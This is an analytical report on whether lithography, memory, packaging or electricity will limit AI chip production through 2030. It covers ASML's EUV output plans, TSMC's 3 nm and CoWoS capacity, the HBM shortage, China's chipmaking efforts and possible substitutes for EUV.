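Reports conflict on whether ZEISS is limiting ASML's output. Patel argued in March that ZEISS and ASML's other suppliers were not trying to expand nearly enough. ZEISS was expanding its German factories to relieve a critical constraint on ASML's output, according to a July article on the Taiwanese news site DIGITIMES, *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026). In October, Fouquet told investors that ASML's suppliers, including ZEISS, were not the limiting factor, according to Khaleej Times.

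Patel and Fouquet may both be right, because they had different numbers of machines in mind. Patel thinks AI companies' plans call for a couple of hundred machines a year, while Fouquet was discussing plans for 110 to 120. Fouquet also had an interest in reassuring investors. If suppliers are not the limit, the most likely constraint is ASML's own assembly space, at least until the new campus opens.

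### The fear of building too much

ASML's sales depend on how fast chip production is growing, not on how large it is. ASML's current plans would give chipmakers about 450 EUV machines by the end of 2027 and another 110 in 2028, expanding the fleet by 24%. If chipmakers expanded it by only 12%, they would need 54 new machines, about half of what ASML had planned to sell, even though chip production would still be growing. Replacement orders would make up little of the difference, because almost all the old machines are still in use.

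This helps explain ASML's caution after 2022. In March 2022, Wennink warned that chipmakers would face two years of equipment shortages and that ASML needed to raise its capacity by "significantly more than 50 per cent". Intel sent its own manufacturing experts to help (The Hamden Journal). At the peak of the boom, ASML could meet only about half the demand for its machines, according to van Gerven.

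Demand then weakened as the memory market slumped in 2023, and ASML's EUV sales fell in 2024. If ASML had doubled its EUV capacity to meet 2022 demand, much of that capacity would have stood idle in 2024 and 2025.

ASML has also been too pessimistic. In July 2025 it said that it could not confirm any growth for 2026 (SiliconANGLE (2025)). It now expects its 2026 revenue to be 36% higher than in 2025. It had also planned to make fewer DUV immersion machines in 2026, but had to speed up production again when orders recovered. ASML misjudged demand less than a year ahead, even though few companies know more about chipmakers' plans.

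Patel thinks this caution builds up along the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic know how much computing power they want, Nvidia plans for a little less, and some companies further back plan for only half. By the time they all accept that demand is real, they have lost years when they could have been building factories.

A shortage also benefits ASML, since customers have no other supplier of EUV machines. Nick Rossolillo, an investor in the company, told NDTV Profit that limited capacity "protects the business" by leaving a backlog of orders to fill in slower years. He expects orders to weaken around 2028–2029, after chipmakers finish several new factories. ASML has also agreed with its main customers on higher prices, which will take full effect from 2028.

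The risk of overbuilding is in some ways lower than in 2022. Chipmakers have more long-term commitments from their own customers, and ASML now requires down payments that Dassen said are "enough to hurt" if a buyer cancels. But ASML is not yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030, even though some customers want to place them. Dassen said he did not want to fill those years with orders from the first customers to ask and then turn others away (Khaleej Times).

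### More wafers from each machine

The quickest way to add capacity is to upgrade machines already in factories. ASML said in July that many of the upgrades are mainly software, so the machine hardly has to stop. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrades was €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million more than it had forecast, and Dassen attributed the difference mainly to upgrades.

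New machines are also getting faster. In April, ASML raised the rated speed of its current standard model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. The next model, the NXE:3800F, will expose 260. ASML will introduce it in small quantities in 2027 and larger numbers from 2028. At their rated speeds, 110 of the new machines could expose as many wafers as 124 of the current ones, so the faster model would add slightly more capacity than the dozen extra machines that ASML is considering for 2028.

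A larger gain should come from a brighter light source. Reuters reported that in February 2026 ASML's researchers showed they could produce 1,000 watts of EUV light under the conditions of a customer's factory, up from 600 watts in current machines. The new source fires about 100,000 tin droplets a second and shapes each one with two small laser bursts instead of one. ASML told Reuters that the brighter source should raise each machine's output from 220 wafers an hour to about 330 by the end of the decade, though in April it gave the date as 2031.

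The light source probably can't deliver all of that gain by itself. Each wafer takes 16.4 seconds at 220 wafers an hour and 10.9 seconds at 330, a saving of 5.5 seconds. Raising the source's power from 600 watts to 1,000 shortens exposure by 40% but doesn't speed up loading, aligning and moving the wafer. For brighter light alone to save 5.5 seconds, exposure would have to take 13.6 of the original 16.4 seconds, leaving less than three for the other steps. Those steps took about 10 seconds on the older NXE:3400C, so ASML is probably also counting on faster wafer stages.

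The brighter source should help most in factories that use a high dose of light. Michael Purvis, who leads the work on ASML's light source, sees a reasonably clear path to 1,500 watts and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000.

### ASML's plan and Patel's forecast

Patel's estimate of 200 GW of AI chips a year assumed that ASML would make just over 100 machines a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion by its suppliers. Four months later, ASML said it was looking into making about 110 in 2028. If it fell 13% short of that, as it did with its 2019 target, it would still make about 96, close to Patel's figure for 2030. High-NA machines could bring the 2028 total to about 130, since ASML planned in early 2024 to deliver 20 of them a year by then, according to Tom's Hardware.

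The effect on the number of machines in 2030 is smaller, because most of them will come from earlier years. Patel forecasts about 430 new machines from 2026 to 2030, for a total of 700. If ASML reaches 110 machines a year in 2028 and stays there, it will add 480, for a total of about 750. If the new campus lets it keep increasing output by 30% a year, it will add about 590, for a total of 860. On Patel's other assumptions, these totals would raise the ceiling from 200 GW to about 215 GW and 245 GW, respectively.

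Under ASML's plans, the number of EUV machines would grow 1.9-fold in three years and their total rated output 2.3-fold, or about 32% a year. The output estimate assumes that the 300 or so machines shipped by the start of 2026 have an average rated speed of 160 wafers an hour, and that new ones are rated at 230 in 2026 and 2027 and 260 in 2028. Actual output would grow at the same rate if it stayed the same fraction of rated output. Upgrades to older machines would increase output further.

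## Are memory, packaging or electricity tighter limits than lithography?

In 2025, packaging and memory held back AI chip production more than lithography did. In 2026, AI chip designers' orders also filled TSMC's 3 nm production lines, and memory became scarcer, mainly because chipmakers had no factory space for more machines. Patel expects EUV machines to become the tightest limit in 2028 or 2029, once new factories open. Electricity delays some data centres, but developers have secured power faster than a leading forecast assumed.

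### What ran short in 2025

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of three components went to the four largest AI chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Component | World supply for chips made in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nm) | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |
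| HBM | $31.6 billion | over 90% |

To find the supply of logic wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from these processes by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up the result because TSMC has about 90% of the market. For demand, it started from estimated sales of each AI chip and added Nvidia's and AMD's stocks of parts and unsold chips. It then worked out how much silicon, packaging and memory those chips needed, allowing for defects. Factories use components months before a chip is sold, so the logic figure covers wafers from about September 2024 to August 2025.

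Companies do not publish sales or defect rates for each chip, so Epoch AI repeated the calculation with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. *AI Chip Components* reports that in about 5% of these simulations, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced. Some inputs must therefore be slightly off, but the annual totals agree with several independent estimates. An error of a few percentage points would be small compared with the gap between 12% and 90%.

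The 12% figure is more informative. Hardly anything except AI chips uses HBM or CoWoS, so AI designers would have a large share of both even if neither were scarce. But many products use advanced logic wafers, and AI designers took only about 400,000 of them. Logic lithography was not the limit that year, because with more memory and packaging, AI designers could have outbid phone and PC makers for many of the remaining wafers.

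### TSMC's 3 nm lines fill up

Until 2026, most AI chips came from TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, while Apple and other makers of phones and PCs used most of the 3 nm capacity. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are now moving to 3 nm. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

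By June, TSMC had raised its 3 nm output to as many as 175,000 wafers a month but still couldn't meet AI demand (Sohail, 2026, *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*). Chiam and colleagues expected the lines to run at over 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of the year, partly because TSMC was moving some steps to other factories. In September, both 3 nm and 2 nm wafers were still in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

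Taking more wafers from phones would help only a little. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would make about 700,000 more Rubins. At 2,500 watts each, those would fill 1.75 GW of data centres. All the smartphone wafers would be enough for about 7 GW, whereas Patel expected America alone to add about 20 GW in 2026.

TSMC is short of wafers because it invested too little a few years ago. Its capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as spending on AI took off, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. TSMC's capital spending rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and the company plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026)). But a factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that the 2026 spending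 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027.

TSMC is building 20 factories and plans to convert some of its 5 nm lines to 3 nm, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). TSMC's second Arizona factory should begin production in the third quarter of 2027, and new 3 nm factories in Taiwan and Japan should follow in 2028, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

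The immediate shortage is of clean rooms, not lithography machines. Patel estimated that the industry was adding 20 to 30 GW of computing capacity in 2026. At his rate of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, printing the chips for that would occupy 70 to 105 of the roughly 300 machines in existence. This is only a rough guide, because his rate is for Rubin and most of the Nvidia chips sold in 2026 are older Blackwells. But machines could run short soon after the clean rooms are ready. By July, TSMC's forecast of its equipment needs had risen to 1.9 times the original estimate, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

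### Packaging grows faster than wafer supply

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package about 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Patel considers packaging much simpler than making chips, which helps explain how TSMC expanded its packaging capacity nearly fivefold in two years.

CoWoS capacity stayed tighter in the months after March than Chiam and colleagues had expected. They had described it that month as tight but easing, and argued that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging lines than its supply of 3 nm wafers could fill. In July Wei called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By October TSMC was considering a price rise of up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware. Chips also take longer to test after packaging. Blackwell reportedly takes three to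 four times as long as the H100's generation, and Rubin may take up to seven times as long.

Estimates of future capacity differ, and TSMC has confirmed none of them. Tom's Hardware cites just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) reports a slower expansion, from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028, which is still growth of 41% a year.

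Chip designers can also use other packaging suppliers, and specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor already do some of the work. Intel has a rival method, EMIB-T, which joins dies through small silicon bridges set into the base of the package. TecnoAndroid reports that EMIB-T could provide the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month by 2028.

### The memory shortage

Ordinary memory is too slow to replace HBM. According to Patel, about 13 mm of a chip's edge has room for one stack of the HBM used in Rubin. The stack has 2,048 connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, or roughly 2.5 trillion bytes a second in all. Ordinary memory in the same space would deliver at most 128 billion bytes a second, about a twentieth as much.

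HBM needs about three times as much DRAM wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, according to Chiam and colleagues. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Newer processors also carry more HBM. Rubin has 50% more than the first Blackwell chips, and Nvidia plans to give its successor, Rubin Ultra, about four times as much as Rubin.

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and, according to Patel, built no new factories for three to four years. When prices rose, they took another three to six months to start building factories, which take about two years to complete. Samsung's next large plant and a new Micron plant in Japan will open around 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026).

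Selling fewer consumer devices would free only a limited amount of memory for AI. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% fall in sales of phones, PCs and other devices would free about 7% of the world's DRAM, equal in bits to nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM. But each bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, so the same wafers would make only about 20–27% more HBM. Their central forecast was a smaller fall in sales, of 10–15%. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that it is about as profitable as HBM, which gives manufacturers less reason to switch.

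Memory makers expect a long shortage. In March the chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, said that the supply of wafers was more than 20% below demand and would not catch up until about 2030. SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, Maruccia reports analysts' estimates that supply will cover about 60% of HBM demand at the end of 2027. He also reports that memory output needs to grow 12% a year and will probably grow 7.5%. Those growth rates would leave a gap of only about 8% after two years, so they probably cover a different part of the market from the 60% estimate.

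SK Hynix benefits when customers fear a memory shortage, but there is other evidence of one. Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, a report from the research firm Gartner, expects DRAM supply to stay tight through 2030, with no real relief from new factories before 2028. Buyers have also signed long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

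Investors are less sure that the memory shortage will last. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by more than half from their mid-year peak on fears that spending on AI would slow. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, suggested that the new factories could open just as demand weakens. Memory makers have had gluts before, most recently in 2023. The shortage is therefore much more certain for 2027 than for 2030.

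### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI asked how large a training run could be by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it. It estimated a separate limit for each resource:

| Resource | Available to one training run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1–5 GW | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Electricity across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
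| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Time for signals to pass between chips | – | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Epoch AI's overall estimate for the largest feasible training run was about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Epoch expected electricity to run short first and chips second. Its median projection for chips was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, while a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would need only about 20 million. The order was a best guess, because the ranges for electricity and chips overlap widely.

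The electricity estimate starts from the 27 MW that Llama 3.1 405B needed. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times as large would need about 6 GW. Epoch AI also expected the capacity of American data centres to grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW, with about 30 GW of that for AI. The largest developer might have a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share for one run, or 8 GW.

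Several of these assumptions now look too low:

| Epoch AI's assumption in 2024 | Since then |
|---|---|
| Output of leading-edge wafers grows 5–20% a year | Perhaps 30–45% in the first year |
| About 20% of those wafers go to AI chips | About 12% in 2025; just under 60% of 3 nm wafers in 2026 |
| Packaging capacity grows 30–100% a year | About 85% in 2025 |
| American data centres have about 30 GW for AI by 2030 | About 20 GW of new capacity expected in 2026 alone |

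The figure for wafer growth is the weakest. It compares Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's capacity in early 2024 with TSMC's share of the supply in the 2025 study, which used a different method. The starting estimate was also very uncertain, at 2.2 million wafers a year with a range of 1.2 to 4 million.

AI's share of wafers has clearly passed the 20% that Epoch AI assumed. TSMC earned 33% of its revenue from 3 nm chips and 28% from 5 nm chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Since 5 nm wafers are cheaper, TSMC probably makes about as many of them as 3 nm wafers. If AI takes nearly 60% of the 3 nm wafers, it takes nearly 30% of the two combined, even before counting Blackwell chips, which TSMC makes on the 5 nm family.

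If a higher share of leading-edge wafers goes to AI, more AI chips will be available by 2030. Epoch AI calculated that giving AI all of TSMC's leading-edge wafers would increase the possible compute about tenfold. But this gain ends once AI's share reaches 100%. If AI already uses 86% of 3 nm production in 2027, giving it the rest would add only 16% to its supply of those wafers. After that, the supply can grow only as fast as chipmakers build and equip factories.

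### Is electricity the tighter limit?

Patel thinks Epoch AI's order is the wrong way round, because data centres and power supplies are simpler and quicker to build than chip factories. The building times support him for some ways of supplying a data centre with electricity but not for others. Patel gives the times for data centres and chip factories, and Epoch AI gives the rest.

| Project | Time needed |
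|---|---|
| Data centre | Under a year; eight months at the fastest |
| Gas or solar plant | Under two years |
| Delivery of a large transformer | Up to two years |
| Chip factory | Two to three years |
| Power station of more than 3 GW | About five years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the American grid | Five years on average |
| Long-distance power line | About ten years |

A data centre takes longer to build than a chip factory if it has to wait for new power lines, but it can be ready sooner if it generates its own electricity. Patel expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to have its own supply. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generators, including ship engines and fuel cells. Patel also points out that the grid keeps about 20% of its capacity for a few very hot days. If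 batteries covered those peaks, data centres could use roughly 200 GW of existing capacity, though he admits that regulations make this difficult.

Developers can afford inefficient generators because chips cost so much more. Patel estimates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour to $1.50. That estimate understates the cost for later chips. Epoch AI expected a dollar to buy eight times as much computing power by 2030 but energy efficiency to improve only fourfold, so each dollar of chips would need twice as much power. It expected power to cost about 40% as much as the chips by then, which is expensive but probably wouldn't stop anyone who can afford the chips.

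Recent growth supports Patel. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026 and about 10 GW a year later, though much of that power is used to serve users, not train models. Epoch AI had expected the largest developer to have about 10 GW in 2030. Wei said in January that cloud companies had told him "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that they had started arranging power five or six years earlier. TSMC has since sent teams to America to check on construction and power, and Wei reported in October that the cloud companies were ready (UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026)).

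TSMC has good reason to check that its customers' data centres will be ready, since delays would leave it with idle factories. But its customers are competing for wafers, so they have an interest in appearing ready. Some projects are running late. Patel mentions delays at several cloud companies, and Ganglani lists construction bottlenecks among investors' worries in October.

Local opposition or difficulty getting permits can also stop a project that has the money and equipment it needs. xAI had so much regulatory trouble around Memphis that it built a power plant across the state border to supply its data centres. Patel says developers can go to thinly populated parts of Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico. They would have to bring workers with them, though, and he calls labour a "humongous constraint". A 1.2 GW site in Texas had about 5,000 people working on it. At that rate, building 100 GW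 at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and America has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects companies to reduce the number of workers needed on site by assembling whole rows of servers in Asian factories.

Adding 20 or 30 GW of electricity supply a year for AI looks feasible, but powering all the chips that EUV machines might eventually allow would be much harder. The middle estimate for 2030 was enough chips for 110 GW of new data centres a year. Patel says over 70% of AI data centres are in America. If that continued, the country would need to add about 77 GW of supply a year for AI, before allowing for losses. It added an average of 25 GW of gas power a year from 2000 to 2010, during a boom in gas plants. Epoch AI thought that adding more than about 100 GW in total by 2030 would take an unprecedented effort. Chips are the tighter limit now, but electricity could become so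 again if chip production grew several-fold.

### Memory and processors need the same machines

Ending the memory shortage will take EUV machines as well as buildings. Patel says EUV accounts for about 28% of the cost of a 3 nm logic wafer. For DRAM, the share has risen from the low or middle teens to the high teens, and he expects it to pass 20%.

By Patel's figures, printing the chips for 10 GW of Rubins would occupy 35 lithography machines for a year, about 14 of them for memory. If HBM needed more wafer area per bit, memory would require more machines.

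SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and TSMC all plan to open factories in 2027 and 2028, when ASML expects to have too few machines for everyone. If the memory makers get the machines they want, TSMC may have to wait longer for its own. If TSMC gets them first, it could make more processors than there is HBM for.

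## What could make up for too few EUV machines or an end to shrinking?

No other technology is likely to replace EUV machines before 2030. Chipmakers could get more AI chips from the factories they already have. Their 7 nm lines might supply the equivalent of 10 to 14 GW of Rubin chips a year, and the advanced wafers that now go into phones, PCs and other products might supply about 30 GW. Larger packages would help if transistors stopped shrinking, but not if lithography machines ran short. Better algorithms could matter more than any of these, although they would let developers do more with the same training compute rather than increase the amount of it.

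### New designs on old production lines

TSMC's first 7 nm process doesn't use EUV, so it could make AI chips even if EUV machines were scarce. Dwarkesh Patel suggested this in a March interview with Dylan Patel. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, is about a third as fast as a first-generation Blackwell on 16-bit numbers, but part of that gap comes from design improvements that engineers could also use in 7 nm chips. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that a wafer of redesigned 7 nm chips would do half as much computing as a modern wafer, and that TSMC could make about 150,000 such wafers a month, as many as at 3 nm. He suggested that this might add 50 or 100 GW.

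Half is a little optimistic. The middle column below is for a hypothetical 7 nm chip that has the A100's transistor density and does as much 16-bit arithmetic per transistor as Nvidia's recent chips.

| | A100 (7 nm) | Redesigned 7 nm chip | Rubin (3 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million transistors per mm² | 66 | 66 | 210 |
| Trillion FLOP/s per billion transistors | 5.8 | 12 | 11.9 |
| Trillion FLOP/s per mm² | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

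Redesigning a 7 nm chip doubles its output per square millimetre, but Rubin, a 3 nm chip, still does 3.2 times as much. Comparing the logic density of TSMC's two processes instead gives a ratio of 2.4. A 7 nm wafer would therefore do about 30–40% of the work of a 3 nm wafer.

The estimate in gigawatts is further off. At 150,000 wafers a month, TSMC would make 1.8 million a year. A gigawatt of Rubins takes 55,000 3 nm wafers, so even if each old wafer did half as much work as a 3 nm wafer, a year's output would replace only 16 GW of Rubins. At 30–40% as much work, it would replace 10 to 14 GW. The old chips would also need more electricity for the same work, perhaps 1.7 times as much if energy use scales with the spacing of the wires.

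Memory also limits the gain, because HBM needs EUV no matter how the processor is made. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 2 million EUV exposures, of which 3 nm logic accounts for 1.1 million. Moving that logic to 7 nm would still leave 0.9 million, so even with unlimited 7 nm wafers, the world's EUV machines could support at most 2.2 times as much AI computing power.

Dylan Patel's main objection was that chips lose time communicating. Large models run on many chips at once. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, served its model on 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens of trillions of bytes a second or more within a chip, about one trillion between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. If each chip does less, data has to cross the slower links between chips more often. Patel said Blackwell outperforms the H100's generation about 20-fold when serving DeepSeek's model or another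 Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, at 100 tokens a second. Blackwell is only two or three times as fast at arithmetic, though.

That comparison is weak evidence about old processes, because TSMC makes both generations on its 5 nm family. Much of Blackwell's advantage comes from its network, which connects 72 GPUs at full speed instead of eight, and engineers could build a similar network for 7 nm chips. Patel accepted that some improvements would carry over and others would not, but did not quantify either. His example is also about answering users quickly. Training can process large batches because no user is waiting for a reply, so it may lose less performance on older chips.

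He did not rule out the idea. If computing power became valuable enough, buyers might accept the higher cost and power use. But a new chip would take more than a year to design, and making it would displace other work on the 7 nm lines.

Keeping old AI chips running is easier. Patel had seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts to rent H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, when the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. Prices like these give owners a reason not to retire old chips, which preserves computing power but doesn't add any.

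### More dies in each package

If transistors stopped shrinking while wafers remained plentiful, designers could keep making GPUs faster by joining more dies in each package. Shrinking has recently multiplied the speed of each chip by 1.12 to 1.21 a year. To replace that gain, designers would have to double the number of dies per package every four to six years.

Nvidia went from one die per package to two with Blackwell. Huawei did the same with its Ascend 910 series because, according to Patel, it can improve packaging faster than it can shrink transistors. Tesla's Dojo held 25 chips in a package the size of a whole wafer, but it had no room for HBM and suited older image-recognition networks better than the transformers behind today's language models. Larger packages are harder to cool, and data still moves more slowly between dies than within one.

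Packaging more dies together doesn't reduce the lithography needed, because each extra die needs its own exposures. It also wouldn't help 7 nm chips catch up with 3 nm chips, because designers can join 3 nm dies in the same way.

Manufacturers could reduce the lithography that memory needs by stacking DRAM cells in layers, as they already do in flash storage, instead of laying them side by side. This design, called 3D DRAM, would produce many more bits per EUV exposure. Patel thinks it will very likely arrive, but only at the end of the decade or early in the next, and factories would need extensive re-equipping. If 3D DRAM halved the exposures that memory needs, a gigawatt would take 1.6 million exposures instead of 2 million, and the same machines could support 25% more AI computing power.

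### How China makes advanced chips without EUV

The American government began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. In 2022 the United States introduced much broader export controls, which also covered DUV machines. Chinese chipmakers have still been able to import many DUV machines, and in March Patel said that all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm production used ASML's DUV machines.

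To print the tightest wires on a 7 nm chip with DUV, a factory needs multi-patterning. It can split the pattern between two exposures, or it can print widely spaced lines once, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two thin walls where each line stood. The second method halves the pitch, and repeating it halves the pitch again, but the factory then needs more exposures to cut the lines to length.

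Every repetition adds coating, etching and cleaning, and each of these steps can ruin some of the dies. If a process had 40 extra steps and each spoiled 1% of the dies, about a third would be lost. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that these costs are putting financial pressure on SMIC, China's main foundry, and on Chinese memory makers. Chinese companies say they can get close to 3 nm with DUV, but most of their advanced production remains at around 7 nm.

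TSMC could use the same methods if it ran short of EUV machines. Replacing each of 20 EUV layers with three DUV exposures would add 60 DUV exposures to every 3 nm wafer. Chipmakers are also asking ASML for more DUV machines.

China is also starting to make its own immersion DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the first had gone into production for limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Patel thought China might make around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, but called this a shot in the dark. Chinese manufacturers would have to more than double their output every year to reach that number.

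The Chinese EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Jacobs reports that a team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025, partly by taking apart old machines. The prototype fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but according to James, it had made no chips by August 2026. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Mirrors are one of the main obstacles, and those from the research institute in Changchun are still less accurate than ZEISS's.

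Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that a one-off demonstration was possible but that a machine for mass production was unlikely within ten years. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. If China made its first chips between 2028 and 2030 and then took as long, mass production would begin between 2033 and 2037. The chips would probably go mainly to Chinese companies, so they would do little to relieve a shortage elsewhere.

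### Accelerators, X-rays and stamps

Several companies want to replace the tin plasma in EUV machines or avoid EUV altogether. xLight, an American start-up, is developing a free-electron laser. A particle accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light, and magnets then make them swerve from side to side so they give off intense light. Physicists have produced 13.5 nm light this way in research laboratories, but no chip factory uses a free-electron laser. In December 2025 the American government made a preliminary agreement to provide xLight with up to $150 million, and the company said it was aiming for its first wafers in 2028.

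Brighter light shortens only the exposure. If the other steps still took 10 seconds per wafer, a machine could process at most 360 wafers an hour, however bright the light. ASML already expects to reach about 330 with its own light sources. A particle accelerator would help more in factories that use high doses, but ASML would still have to supply the mirrors and stages.

Shorter wavelengths would improve resolution instead. Halving EUV's wavelength to 6.7 nm would reduce the smallest half-pitch in one exposure from 6 nm to 3 nm at an NA of 0.55. It would also halve the depth of focus, to about 11 nm. The same dose would contain half as many photons, so random defects would become more common. Today's molybdenum and silicon mirrors reflect this light poorly, and new coatings would need layers half as thick.

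Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, has returned to X-ray lithography, which IBM and others gave up on decades ago. In October 2025 it said its accelerator-based machine had printed 12 nm features, and it published images of them. It plans to make chips in its own factories from 2028. The images can confirm the size of the features, but not how many wafers the machine exposes per hour, how well it aligns one layer with the next, or how many chips work.

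Canon's nanoimprint machines press a patterned stamp into liquid resist and harden it with light. Because the stamp forms the pattern directly, diffraction does not limit how small the features can be. Canon began selling a machine in 2023 that it says can make lines 14 nm wide. But the stamp's features have to be the same size as the ones it prints, and contact with the wafer can cause defects and wear the stamp out.

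Patel puts a "very, very low" probability on a simple, easily scaled replacement for EUV appearing by 2030. He thinks particle accelerators could eventually disrupt the industry, though they are large and complicated. None of these methods has yet produced advanced processors in volume, so counting on any of them this decade would be unwise.

### Wafers left to take from phones and PCs

AI is on course to use 86% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2027, so most of the wafers it could still take are on other processes. A rough estimate assumes that TSMC makes 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 150,000 each at 2 nm and 5 nm, and that products other than AI chips use half of the 2 nm and 5 nm wafers. The last column adjusts for the lower density of 5 nm chips but not for the higher density of 2 nm chips.

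| Process | Wafers a month for other products | Equivalent in Rubins, GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 25,000 | 5 |
| 2 nm | 75,000 | 16 |
| 5 nm | 75,000 | 10 |

That comes to about 30 GW, but only if TSMC made no advanced chips for phones, PCs or ordinary servers. Memory makers would also have to supply about 5 million more DRAM wafers a year. The middle estimate of 110 GW for 2030 already includes part of this shift, because it is based on AI using half of all EUV exposures. Raising AI's share to three-quarters would lift that estimate to 165 GW.

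Moving 2 nm wafers from phone chips to AI chips will take time. Patel said in March that the process was then suitable only for phone chips, and that Apple would take most of its output in 2026 and about half in 2027. He expected TSMC to trim Apple's orders but not to drop it as a customer. TSMC also prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary server processors before makers of AI chips because it considers the server processor business more stable, though AI data centres need some of those processors too.

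Falling phone sales will free more memory than advanced logic. Patel's firm forecast that smartphone sales would drop from about 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027, mostly among cheaper models, which rarely use the newest processes. Consumers bear much of the cost. By Patel's figures, the price of the DRAM in an iPhone has risen from about $50 to $150.

### Better algorithms

Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, so if a model takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today, developers could match it a year later with 10<sup>26</sup>. The output of the world's EUV machines, growing by about a third a year, would take four years to triple.

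But developers already benefit from this progress, so algorithms would have to improve faster than before to make up for a shortage of chips. If an end to shrinking slowed the growth of training compute from 4.2x a year to between 3.5x and 3.8x, algorithms would have to improve 3.3x to 3.6x a year instead of 3x. A severe shortage of EUV machines would require a much larger increase.

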